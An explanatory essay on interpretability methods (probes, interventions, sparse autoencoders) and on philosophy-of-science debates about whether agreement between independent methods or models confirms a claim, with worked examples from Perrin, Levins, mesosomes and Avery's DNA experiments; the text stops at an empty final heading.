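# How much agreement between independent research programs should raise confidence in interpretability findings

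## What interpretability researchers claim, and what it means for them to agree

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Its developers choose the training procedure that sets those numbers, but they do not choose, and usually do not know, the method the trained network uses to translate a sentence or pick a chess move. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for that method inside the network by examining the numbers it computes between input and output, and changing some of them to see what happens. Some do this out of scientific curiosity, and many hope to detect deception and other dangerous behavior that tests of the output alone would miss.

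The field's most general claims are still hypotheses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, discuss four of them and note that none has a rigorous proof. The two that matter most here are that networks represent concepts as directions and that they represent more concepts than they have neurons. Groups with different purposes and tools have reported support for both. Research on the insides of networks began in separate communities, including natural language processing and computer vision, which according to Barez and colleagues came together under one name only later. If people working separately reached the same conclusion, that seems like a reason to believe it, but how strong a reason depends on what each group found and how they found it.

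### Activations, features and directions

A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, turns a text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the old ones. The list at one layer for a given input is an *activation*, and each possible list at that layer is a point in the layer's *activation space*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea.

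Suppose that a French sentence produces the activation (2, 1, 3), and that someone claims the model marks French text by the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A direction is an arrow in activation space, in this case an arrow of length one. To measure how far the activation points along it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results, which gives their *dot product*:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6

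An English sentence with the activation (1, 4, −0.5) scores only 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. If French sentences reliably score high and other sentences score low, the direction tracks the property "this text is in French". A *feature* is a property of the input that a network is said to represent internally.

Each of the three numbers belongs to a single unit, or neuron. Early work studied neurons one at a time and found that many respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that becomes active for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars. Researchers look for directions because a direction can draw on many neurons at once and may have a cleaner meaning than any of them.

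Researchers use the word "feature" constantly but define it differently. Bereska and Gavves define features as the basic units of a network's representations, which do not decompose into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict a concept and causally affect its expression. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside a network. Two groups can therefore both report finding features and mean different things.

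### Three methods and what each can show

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that detects a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations. A researcher collects activations for many French and English sentences, labels them, and adjusts the weights until the sum separates the two groups. In the example above, the weights might come out close to (0.6, 0, 0.8). High accuracy on new sentences shows that information about the language is present in the activations and easy to extract. It does not show that the model uses this information, since later layers may ignore it, and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the feature. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game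 Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, which showed that the information was present in linear form under a different description.

An *intervention* changes activations during a run to test whether the output changes as a claim predicts. Adding twice the French direction to the English activation above gives (2.2, 4, 1.1), which raises its score from 0.2 to 2.2. If the model then continues the English sentence in French, the direction has some influence on its behavior. Researchers also delete a direction, or copy activations from one run into another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates copying with two prompts that ask for the capitals of France and Italy. Copying activations from the Italy prompt into the France prompt, and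 checking whether "Rome" replaces "Paris", shows which activations carry the difference between the countries. It doesn't show which activations carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

Interventions give causal evidence, which probes alone cannot, but the evidence has limits. A direction that changes behavior may not be the only or main way the model represents the concept. If deleting a direction has no effect, the model may still have been using it, because the same information may be stored elsewhere. A large enough change can also push the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use, where its behavior is weak evidence of how it normally works.

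Both methods start from a concept that the researcher already has in mind, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) finds directions without one. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0, 1, 0) in the dictionary, an SAE could approximate the French activation (2, 1, 3) as 3.6 times the first plus 1 times the second, which gives (2.16, 1, 2.88). Training rewards close reconstruction and penalizes using many directions at once. Afterwards people, or other language models, look at the texts that most strongly activate each direction and guess what it stands for.

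An SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for, but it is harder to tell whether those features belong to the network or to the tool. An SAE is designed to return directions, so the fact that it returns them is no evidence that the network works with them. The evidence has to come from how well the directions reconstruct the activations, whether they have a consistent meaning, and what happens when someone intervenes on them. Reconstruction can be poor. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million dictionary entries, the model predicted only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

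Combining the three methods can also reveal differences that each would miss alone. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses an SAE to split activations into features, then ranks the features by how closely they align with a probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" is to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answers far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. An accurate probe can therefore use both information that drives the model's answer and information that has little effect on it.

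### The claims themselves

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space, but it doesn't specify how many features. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak form, that networks represent some or many of their features this way, from a strong form, that they represent all or the vast majority this way.

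Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, judged the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative. He warned that evidence for the weak form does not carry over to the strong form, because finding many features that lie along directions is little evidence about the features nobody has found yet. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he should have called the strong form wrong. It has known exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some language models represent in a circle.

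The weak form has the opposite problem, because almost nothing could refute it. If a feature does not lie along a direction, a defender can reply that it was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable version must name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data. It must also state whether the claim is that the feature can be read off the activations or that the model uses it. This requirement makes agreement harder to establish. Two groups may both endorse the weak form when one has read a grammatical property off one model and the other has changed the tone of another model's writing. It takes further work to find out whether they agree on anything more specific.

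*Superposition* is the claim that networks represent more features than their activation space has dimensions, by using directions that overlap slightly instead of being at right angles. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with a small model that represents five features in two dimensions, which can work because only a few features are present at a time.

### Four kinds of agreement

When researchers say that a finding has held up, they may mean any of several things.

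The simplest kind of agreement is repetition, where someone runs the same study again, with the same method and the same kind of model, and gets the same result. This guards against chance results and mistakes in the original work. It matters for SAEs because their training is sensitive to its random starting point. But a repetition also repeats any flaw in the method. If a probe meant to detect French actually detects accented letters, a second probe built the same way will detect them too.

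Researchers can also apply different methods to one model, for instance by finding a direction with a probe and then testing it with an intervention. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such cross-checks and treat a conflict between two methods as a sign that the explanation is wrong. They cite cases in which different approaches produced different interpretations of the same phenomenon, so agreement is not automatic. Such agreement still applies to only one model, and often a single team chose both methods and the data.

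This report is about a broader kind of agreement, in which different *research programs* reach the same conclusion. A research program is a line of work with its own motive, methods and literature, often spanning several groups. Linguists who train probes to learn what information about syntax a model encodes belong to a different program from safety researchers who build SAEs in the hope of a complete catalog of a model's concepts. When both conclude that networks represent features as directions, they agree despite having used different tools, models and data, asked different questions, and hoped for different results.

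Counting papers is a poor way to measure this kind of agreement. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of the work they classified assumes the hypothesis to justify a linear method, without testing it. The success of such a paper may lend the hypothesis some indirect support, but it does not add an independent finding in its favor.

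Finally, different models may learn similar representations, which researchers call *universality*. Barez and colleagues find better support for the claim that models share recurring algorithms than for the claim that their internal representations match. This is agreement between networks, not investigators, so a single laboratory could establish it by examining ten models with one method. If the result holds, it shows that a finding is not a quirk of one network. It doesn't rule out an artifact of the method, because a method that produces the appearance of directions wherever it is applied would do so in all ten models.

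### How evidence changes the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much evidence, such as agreement between research programs, should raise confidence in a claim. It is convenient to apply using odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The odds before considering the new evidence are the *prior odds*. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the *posterior odds*, the odds after taking the evidence into account.

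Suppose that two programs would both report support for a claim with probability 60% if it were true and 10% if it were false. The likelihood ratio of their agreement is then 60/10 = 6, and

1/4 × 6 = 6/4

or 3 to 2 in favor, a probability of 60%. Now keep everything the same except the second figure. If the programs would have agreed with probability 60% even though the claim was false, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. The reports might be just as careful and the agreement just as striking to a reader, yet they would give no reason to change one's mind.

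Most of the dispute about agreement is over that second figure, how likely the programs were to agree on something false. Philosophers of science have taken three broad positions. Some give great weight to a *robust result*, one that researchers reach in several different ways, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if several unlike methods all went wrong in the same direction. Others reply that several programs can report the same wrong result without any coincidence if they have a *shared flaw*, a single false assumption or faulty step. A third group holds that the number of programs and their general variety matter less than which rival explanations of the result each new program can rule out.

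## The case for giving agreement great weight

The view that agreement deserves great weight is older than interpretability. In 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell used the term *consilience of inductions* for cases in which a theory that explains one class of facts turns out to explain a different class too. One of his examples was Newton's theory of gravitation, which explained the orbits of the planets and then the slow wobble of the earth's axis. In 1868 Charles Sanders Peirce argued that philosophers should reason as scientists do, relying on many varied arguments more than on any single conclusive one. He compared such reasoning to a cable, which, unlike a chain, can hold even if each part is weak, provided that its fibers are numerous enough and closely connected.

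### Counting atoms and looking at cells

The most famous example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument that molecules exist, which some prominent scientists still doubted in the first years of the twentieth century. His book *Les Atomes* (1913) included a table of thirteen ways to determine Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole of a substance (for instance, in 18 grams of water). The methods drew on phenomena including the viscosity of gases, the jittering of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky, the glow of hot bodies and the decay of radium. The results lay between roughly 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³.

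Some of these methods had very little in common. Depositing one mole of silver from a solution takes about 96,500 coulombs of electric charge, and each silver atom takes up one elementary charge. Physicists measured that elementary charge on tiny charged droplets, and its modern value is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. Dividing the charge per mole by the charge per atom gives 6.0 × 10²³ atoms in a mole. Another method uses radium, which emits alpha particles that each turn into a helium atom. An experimenter can count the particles, measure how much helium collects, and work out how many atoms a mole of helium contains. It is hard to think of an error in measuring the droplets' charge that would also distort the measured volume of helium.

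The philosopher Wesley Salmon argued in 1984 that this agreement would be close to a miracle if atoms did not exist. There would be no reason for numbers from droplets, radium and the sky to match unless the experiments were all counting the same kind of thing. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) calls this the most celebrated example of an "argument from coincidence".

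Perrin's methods shared some theory. Dethier (2022), in *The Unity of Robustness*, points out that Perrin could calculate Avogadro's number from the movement of a suspended grain only because Einstein had worked out how that movement depends on the energy of the surrounding molecules. Several entries in the table came from suspended grains, so they should count for less than the same number of unrelated methods.

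Ian Hacking made a similar argument about microscopes in 1983. Under an electron microscope, blood platelets contain small dark spots called dense bodies. To check that the instrument does not create them, a biologist can mount the platelets on a grid with lettered squares and look at the same squares through a fluorescence microscope, which uses light and fluorescent dyes. The spots appear in the same places. The two instruments depend on unrelated physics, and Hacking thought it preposterous that two unrelated processes should repeatedly produce the same false pattern. The argument holds even if nobody knows what dense bodies are. It does require the processes to be unrelated, including how the samples are prepared. For years, sample preparation misled microbiologists into thinking that bacteria contained structures called mesosomes.

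### How the errors multiply

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, expressed Peirce's metaphor of the chain and the cable mathematically, using the theory engineers use to calculate how often machines fail. He began with the chain, treating each step of an argument as failing with probability p, independently of the others. The conclusion is secure only if all m steps succeed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^m. With a 5% risk at each of 20 steps, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A long argument is therefore weaker than its weakest step, because any of the other steps can fail too.

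Now suppose that there are n separate ways to reach the same conclusion, each of which errs with probability p, and that one sound way is enough. The conclusion loses all its support only if every one of them errs, and if they err independently the probability of that is

p × p × ... × p = pⁿ

If three independent methods are each wrong one time in five, the probability that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. With five such methods, it is 0.03%. Even ten methods that are no better than a coin toss are all wrong only about once in a thousand times. A conclusion supported by several methods is therefore more secure than any one of them could make it, and it can survive the loss of one. Wimsatt suggested that this is why a contradiction in one part of a scientific theory rarely brings down the rest, since the damage stops spreading when it reaches results that have other support.

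The 0.8% is the probability that all three methods go wrong, not the probability that a claim is false once all three support it. That second probability also depends on the prior odds. Suppose each method supports a true claim with probability 80% and a false one with probability 20%. Each supporting result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and three independent ones multiply them by 64. A claim that started at 1 to 4 ends at 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. One that started at 1 to 1,000 ends at 64 to 1,000, a probability of only 6%.

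Agreement is also stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. A faulty measurement of Avogadro's number could have come out almost anywhere. If faulty methods scatter evenly over ten possible values, three of them will land on the same value one time in a hundred, so the chance that all three err and still agree falls from 0.8% to 0.008%. This reduction doesn't apply to a yes-or-no claim, such as that a network represents a certain feature as a direction, because all methods that wrongly answer "yes" agree automatically.

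This argument requires the methods to be independent, meaning that once we take the truth or falsity of the claim as given, learning that one method got it right doesn't change the probability that another did. Wimsatt used the term "illusory robustness" for cases in which researchers wrongly assume independence. He thought there was one in evolutionary biology, where several models agreed that natural selection between groups of animals has no real effect. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, he attributed this agreement to an assumption that all the models shared.

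### Agreement among models that are all false

Perrin's methods were all measurements, in which the thing measured affects the reading. The population biologist Richard Levins extended the argument to theoretical models, whose results are not affected in this way by what they represent. Such a model is a set of equations or a simulation that represents part of the world, and it always contains simplifications that its maker knows to be false. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) recommends treating the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that if the models all lead to a similar result, it probably comes from the shared assumption and not from any of the simplifications.

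Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that treating agreement between models as evidence would be confirmation without observation. A biologist who compares models learns something about the models but gains no new facts about animals. If she knows that at least one of the models is true, then a result that all of them imply must be true, but biologists seldom know this. If she knows that they are all false, or has no idea whether any is true, their agreement may come from something the models share but the world lacks. For example, every model in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population implies that the population is infinite. Orzack and Sober also doubted that anyone could say what independence between such models means. Models of the same thing often contradict one another,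 so they are not logically independent, and it makes little sense to treat them as random draws from a pool.

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) uses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation to illustrate the difficulty. In the model, people on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbors belong to their own group. If some result holds however far people can see across the board, that establishes the result for actual cities only if one of those versions of the model correctly describes them.

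Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, answered by looking closely at one example, the Volterra principle. It concerns predators and their prey, and in its simplest form it comes from two equations:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. The prey multiply at rate r, and the predators die at rate m. How readily predators catch prey is given by a, and how efficiently they turn prey into offspring by b. The two populations rise and fall in endless cycles. Setting both equations to zero gives their long-run averages, which are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. With r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, both averages are 10 (in thousands, say).

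A poison that kills both species might lower r to 0.8 and raise m to 0.7. The averages would then be 8 predators and 14 prey, which is more prey than before the poison. This effect is called the Volterra principle. It matters to farmers because a pesticide that also kills a pest's natural enemies can make the pest more common.

The equations are unrealistic in many ways. For example, the prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. Weisberg therefore considered a second model in which the environment can support only a fixed number of prey. With a limit of 100, the averages start at 9 predators and 10 prey, and the poison changes them to about 6.9 predators and 14 prey. The endless cycles of the first model disappear, which shows that they depended on the missing limit, but the effect of the poison remains. It also remains in a third model, which limits how much each predator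 can eat. Houkes and colleagues recount that Weisberg and Reisman later found the same effect in simulations that follow individual animals instead of whole populations.

According to Weisberg, the comparison yields a *robust theorem*, a conditional statement that links the structure the models share to the result they share. Other things being equal, if the number of predators depends mostly on how fast the prey multiply, and the number of prey mostly on how fast the predators die, then a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators. Biologists still have to find out by observation whether a particular lake or field has this structure.

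On this account, comparing models identifies the theorem but does not confirm it. The confirmation comes from earlier experience that equations of this type can represent populations adequately, which Weisberg calls "low-level confirmation". This answers the objection that the theorem is confirmed without observation, but it gives up much of what made Levins's slogan attractive, because agreement between models no longer confirms anything by itself.

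### Whether such models can be independent

Kuorikoski and colleagues argued that Orzack and Sober had treated each model as simply true or false, when a model is a collection of assumptions, some much more credible than others. Economists may be fairly confident in the *substantial* assumptions, which describe the mechanism they care about, but have no confidence in the *tractability* assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives when they exchange one tractability assumption for another, they have less reason to fear that it depends on a false assumption.

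Kuorikoski and colleagues use the example of Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. In the model, firms save money by producing on a large scale, transporting goods costs money, and only some workers can move. Industry concentrates when the savings from scale are large, firms have strong market power and transport is cheap. To avoid modeling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that a fraction of each shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists replaced the melting with ordinary transport costs and also changed the formula for consumers' preferences, and the main result still held. When others added a cost for transporting farm goods, the result sometimes failed. Kuorikoski and colleagues consider that failure informative too, because farm transport is a real cause that Krugman's model left out.

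To connect this with Wimsatt's argument, they needed some form of independence. They required it of the tractability assumptions, because the models share the same core. If the result is correct, the probability of deriving it with one assumption should be roughly independent of the probability of deriving it with another.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, showed that this condition is not credible. She compared models with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person on them weighs 300 pounds, because weight causes the readings. No similar causal process connects the facts about an economy or a lake to what follows from a set of equations, so when several models with false assumptions reach the same conclusion, its truth does not by itself explain their agreement.

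Independence fails for a related reason. Someone who already knows a person's weight learns nothing from one scale's reading about what a second scale will show. But someone who already knows that a pesticide increases the prey population, and derives this result from one model, will expect to derive it from the next model with the same core, so the two derivations do not meet the independence condition.

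Harris then considered a better version, in which we take as given that the result depends on the core. A biologist who accepts this expects every model with that core to produce the result, so a success with one model should tell her little about the next. But Harris found that the condition still fails in most cases, because the models usually share other simplifications that link their results. If at most one of two rival formulas is close to the truth, their results are also linked in the opposite direction, since a success with the first suggests that the second is the inaccurate one.

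*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, concedes that the original condition fails and that agreement among models does not in general support an argument from coincidence. It maintains that small gains in confidence never needed the condition, because each new derivation shows that the result does not depend on a particular false assumption. Great confidence, however, requires every assumption in the family of models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to the result.

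Suppose an economist believes that exactly one thing is responsible for Krugman's result. She gives the core mechanism a probability of 40%, the melting goods 30%, and some other simplification that all the models share 30%. She then derives the same result with ordinary transport costs. This rules out the melting goods, so the probabilities become about 57% for the core mechanism and 43% for the shared simplification. Her confidence in the core mechanism has risen even though the models are far from independent. But ten more models that differ only in their transport costs would leave it at 57%. To raise it further, she has to vary the shared simplification, which may be difficult. The reply to Harris accepts that this limits what agreement among global climate models can establish, because they contain so many interconnected assumptions and climate policy calls for a high degree of confidence.

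Orzack and Sober returned to the dispute in 2025. Together with McLoone, they argued that a derivation is a logical truth, which a perfect reasoner would already know, so learning it cannot change any probabilities. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, responds with rules for imperfect reasoners, who do not know what follows from their assumptions until they work it out. This seems to describe scientists well, since they are often surprised by their own models. Lehtinen accepts, however, that the gain is not in itself empirical. It becomes empirical only indirectly, for instance when the same core also produces another result that observation has confirmed.

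### One rule for models and experiments

Dethier thinks that philosophers have exaggerated the difference between models and experiments. The probability calculus contains a general formula for the joint force of two reports:

joint likelihood ratio = ratio for report 1 × ratio for report 2 × (S if the claim is true ÷ S if it is false)

S measures how strongly the two reports are associated. It is the probability of getting both reports divided by what that probability would be if they were independent, so independent reports have an S of 1. The formula has no term for where the reports come from.

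Suppose two reports are each 80% probable if a claim is true and 20% probable if it is false, and are independent of each other if it is true. If they are also independent when the claim is false, they occur together 4% of the time in that case, and the likelihood ratio for the pair is 16. If a common weakness raises that 4% to 15%, the ratio drops to 4.3, so the second report adds almost nothing to the ratio of 4 that the first provides alone. If the methods instead tend to fail in different circumstances, so that they are wrong together only 1% of the time, the ratio is 64. Full independence is therefore neither necessary nor the best case. Dethier concludes that it plays no special role, and that the weight of agreement depends on how much better the claim accounts for the combination of reports than its falsehood does.

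He also answers the objection that models with contradictory assumptions cannot support each other. A model with false assumptions can still give accurate results. Newtonian models of the solar system, for example, are strictly speaking false but predict eclipses very well. Two models that are false in different ways may therefore both be reliable about the same thing.

This changes what Harris's objection is about but does not fully answer it. The formula gives a model's report weight only if the report is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The reason to expect this is obvious for a bathroom scale, but for a model it has to come from something else, such as a record of accurate predictions, which many of the models in this debate lack. Dethier expects agreement among experiments to be the stronger evidence in practice. The more physicists know about molecules, the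 more unrelated ways they can find to measure them, whereas people tend to build many rival models of things they understand poorly. He adds that it is unfair to compare Perrin's table with a handful of nearly identical models and then attribute the difference to models in general.

The parties to the debate largely accept agreement among well-separated measurements as strong evidence. The serious dispute is about agreement among models. According to Houkes and colleagues, philosophers broadly accept that such agreement alone cannot do what Levins's slogan suggests, except under conditions too strict to explain why scientists rely on it so widely. Defenders now mostly claim modest gains, and critics still doubt that these gains concern the world at all.

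Interpretability researchers use both kinds of evidence. Probes and interventions operate on an actual network, so their results depend causally on what is inside it. Agreement among these methods resembles Perrin's case, at least to the extent that they do not fail together. Small artificial networks, such as the one that stores five features in two dimensions, are closer to Levins's models. They are simplified stand-ins for the systems researchers want to understand, and they may agree because they share simplifications.

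## The case that shared flaws can make agreement worthless

Different measurements can also be wrong for the same reason. Microbiologists spent more than twenty years studying what they thought was an organelle, a working part of a cell, but was actually created by the way they prepared their samples. For much of that time, the evidence for it seemed both plentiful and varied.

### Mesosomes

In the 1950s, electron microscopes gave biologists their first detailed view of the inside of bacteria. These microscopes need a vacuum and very thin specimens, so biologists could not use them to look at living cells. They first *fixed* the cells, usually with osmium tetroxide, to preserve their structures, then embedded them in resin and sliced them. In the slices they saw bag-shaped membranes, which Fitz-James (1960) called mesosomes in *Participation of the Cytoplasmic Membrane in the Growth and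 Spore Formation*. He found them in all four species he examined, joined to the cytoplasmic membrane, which encloses the cell's contents, and often touching the DNA.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, list his evidence for mesosomes. He used several fixation techniques and both light and electron microscopes, and reported seeing mesosomes in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists then purified what they took to be mesosomes from several species and ran numerous tests on them. Other researchers proposed functions. One thought mesosomes were the bacterial version of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells. In a popular model, mesosomes attached the DNA to the membrane and divided in two, separating the two copies of the DNA when a cell reproduced.

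Around 1967 the Dutch microscopist Nanne Nanninga began to study bacteria with a technique that needed no chemical fixation. He froze the cells, broke them open in a vacuum and made a metal replica of the broken surface. The frozen cells contained no mesosomes, he recalls in *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* (2023), but mesosomes appeared when he treated cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them. He met disbelief and sometimes open hostility at conferences, and his published conclusion was more cautious than his own view. Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues later examined thin slices of frozen, unfixed bacteria and confirmed that mesosomes were artifacts that formed in large numbers during osmium fixation (*Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, 1983).

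Stegenga and Menon's explanation is that Fitz-James's methods shared a technique for preparing samples. If the preparation damages a cell's membranes, a light microscope and an electron microscope may both accurately show the damage. The difference in the instruments' physics does not protect against this error, because the damage occurs before either instrument is used. Examining more species does not help either if all the samples are prepared the same way.

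The reported sighting in living bacteria does not fit this explanation, since living cells have not been fixed. But it is unclear how reliable that sighting was, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012), bacteria are too small for a light microscope to show mesosomes at all. Some of the evidence also conflicted. Stegenga and Menon cite the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, who found that researchers used agreeing results as an argument for mesosomes and attributed conflicting ones to differences in experimental setup. Treating results this way can make the agreement look stronger than it is.

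More recently, *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (Afonso, Botting and colleagues, 2026) reported inward folds of the membrane that resemble mesosomes in three-dimensional images of frozen, unfixed cells. The finding means that "bacteria have no such structures" was too broad a conclusion to draw from Fitz-James's images. It doesn't show that his images were accurate, because he studied a different kind of bacterium.

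### Weak agreement on a true claim

Shared steps can also weaken the case for something true. Some pneumococci, bacteria that cause pneumonia, look smooth and are dangerous, while others look rough and are harmless. If an experimenter injects a mouse with dead smooth bacteria and live rough ones, live bacteria become smooth and dangerous. Something in the dead cells must have transformed them, and it seemed that this substance might be what genes are made of. Most biologists expected it to be a protein, because proteins were known to vary widely and DNA seemed to be a repetitive structural material.

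In *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation* (1944), Avery, MacLeod and McCarty reported isolating the active material in highly purified form and presented evidence that it was DNA. Stegenga and Menon count six kinds of evidence. The material was close to what was expected of DNA in its proportions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and phosphorus, its absorption of ultraviolet light, its movement in an electric field, and its molecular weight. Enzymes that break down protein and RNA did not affect the material's activity, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA destroyed that activity.

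All six tests used material from the same purification process, although the agreement between chemistry, optics and electricity looks like a smaller version of Perrin's table. Critics argued that the material still contained traces of protein and that this protein caused the observed effect. The chemical tests of the time could miss protein making up as much as 5% of a sample. The enzymes that break down protein might not have reached what remained, especially if nucleic acids surrounded it.

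Some of the six results were more vulnerable to this objection than others. Four of them show what the material mostly consists of, and a sample with 95% DNA and 5% active protein would have produced nearly the same readings as pure DNA. Only the enzyme tests gave any direct evidence of which ingredient caused the transformation. A reader who counted six confirmations would therefore have overestimated the evidence, even though the conclusion was right. Stegenga (2011), in *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene*, describes the reception of the work as mixed, although scientists later celebrated it as evidence that genes are made of DNA. The critics in 1944 had identified a real weakness in the argument, and it took further evidence to show that the conclusion was correct despite it.

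### What independence has to mean

The obvious remedy is to use methods that have nothing important in common. Stegenga and Menon call methods *ontically independent* if they rely on different materials, theories or assumptions. Hacking had this kind of independence in mind when he compared microscopes. Researchers can assess it without considering any particular claim. For example, a light microscope and an electron microscope work differently whatever a biologist wants to find out.

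The calculations in Wimsatt's argument need something else, which Stegenga and Menon call *conditional probabilistic independence*. It concerns two pieces of evidence for a particular claim. Let H be the claim and E₁ and E₂ the two pieces of evidence, and let P(A | B) stand for the probability of A if B is true. Their four conditions are:

1. P(H | E₁) > P(H). The first piece of evidence, taken alone, makes the claim more probable.
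2. P(H | E₂) > P(H). So does the second.
3. P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H). If the claim is true, obtaining one piece of evidence does not change the probability of obtaining the other.
4. P(E₁ and E₂ | not H) = P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | not H). The same holds if the claim is false.

When all four conditions hold, the two pieces of evidence together must support the claim more strongly than either does alone. Conditions 1 and 2 make each likelihood ratio greater than 1, and conditions 3 and 4 allow us to multiply them. The mesosome images violated condition 4. Even if bacteria have no mesosomes, one image that appears to show them makes it more likely that the next will too, because the same chemical can create that appearance in both.

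Two results can meet all four conditions and still provide little support for a claim. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.01, their combined ratio is only about 1.02. Stegenga and Menon therefore distinguish between showing that agreement makes a claim more probable and showing that it justifies believing the claim. Salmon's argument that Perrin's agreement would otherwise be a miracle requires agreement to justify belief, but the four conditions establish only that it makes the claim more probable.

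They also doubt that any two methods ever rest on entirely separate theories, but they think this does no harm if the shared part is well established. Two instruments may both depend on the wave theory of light, for example, but hardly anyone would suggest that they agree because the theory is wrong. Shared assumptions cause trouble when they might well be false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false and that, if it is, every method gives the wrong answer. The chance that they all go wrong is then at least 5%, however many methods there are. By comparison, Wimsatt's formula gave a 0.8% chance for three independent methods that each err one time in five.

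This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing which assumptions are well established. Nanninga describes the fixation and embedding procedure of the late 1950s as a breakthrough because it gave reproducible images of the inside of bacteria. A procedure that damages membranes in the same way each time will also give reproducible images. Microbiologists had good reason to value the technique, but they had not tested whether it damaged membranes, which was the effect that mattered for mesosomes.

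### Two clues that count against the claim together

So far the trouble has come from something the methods share. Stegenga and Menon also argue that evidence can mislead when the methods share nothing of importance. Their example is a murder investigation in which half of the suspects come from La Jolla, a part of San Diego. The detective finds one of the murderer's hairs, which is blond, and some of the murderer's blood, which is type A. The test for hair color has no substantial assumption in common with the test for blood type. Hair and blood type are distributed among the suspects as follows:

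| Out of every 100 suspects | From La Jolla | From elsewhere |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blond, type A | 20 | 40 |
| Blond, another blood type | 40 | 0 |
| Not blond, type A | 40 | 0 |
| Not blond, another blood type | 0 | 60 |

Among suspects from La Jolla, 20 + 40 = 60% are blond, compared with 40% of the others. The hair alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/40 = 1.5, and it raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. The blood alone does exactly the same. If the two clues were independent, the ratio for both would be

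1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

and the probability would rise to about 69%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both characteristics, compared with 40% of the others. The ratio for both clues is in fact

20/40 = 0.5

so the probability falls to one in three. Each clue points toward La Jolla, and the two together point away from it. The clues satisfy conditions 1 and 2 but neither of the other two. In La Jolla, blond hair and type A blood occur together less often than they would by chance, and elsewhere they occur together more often.

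In a second example, two drugs each help a certain kind of patient but form a lethal toxin when combined. A nurse reports that one such patient is receiving the first drug, and a machine shows that the patient is receiving the second. Either report alone would be good news, but someone who hears both should expect the patient to die.

One could object that the evidence in these cases is not independent, because the drugs interact and something must link hair to blood among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon reply that this objection changes what independence means. To judge independence in the revised sense, a researcher has to know the causal details of the case and the claim under test, not just whether the instruments work differently. The revised sense is therefore much closer to probabilistic independence.

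They admit that both examples are contrived and do not suggest that such cases are common in science. The examples show only that using different methods does not guarantee that agreement adds support. Mesosomes are better evidence of a practical danger, since they misled real researchers for years.

### Measuring how much models share

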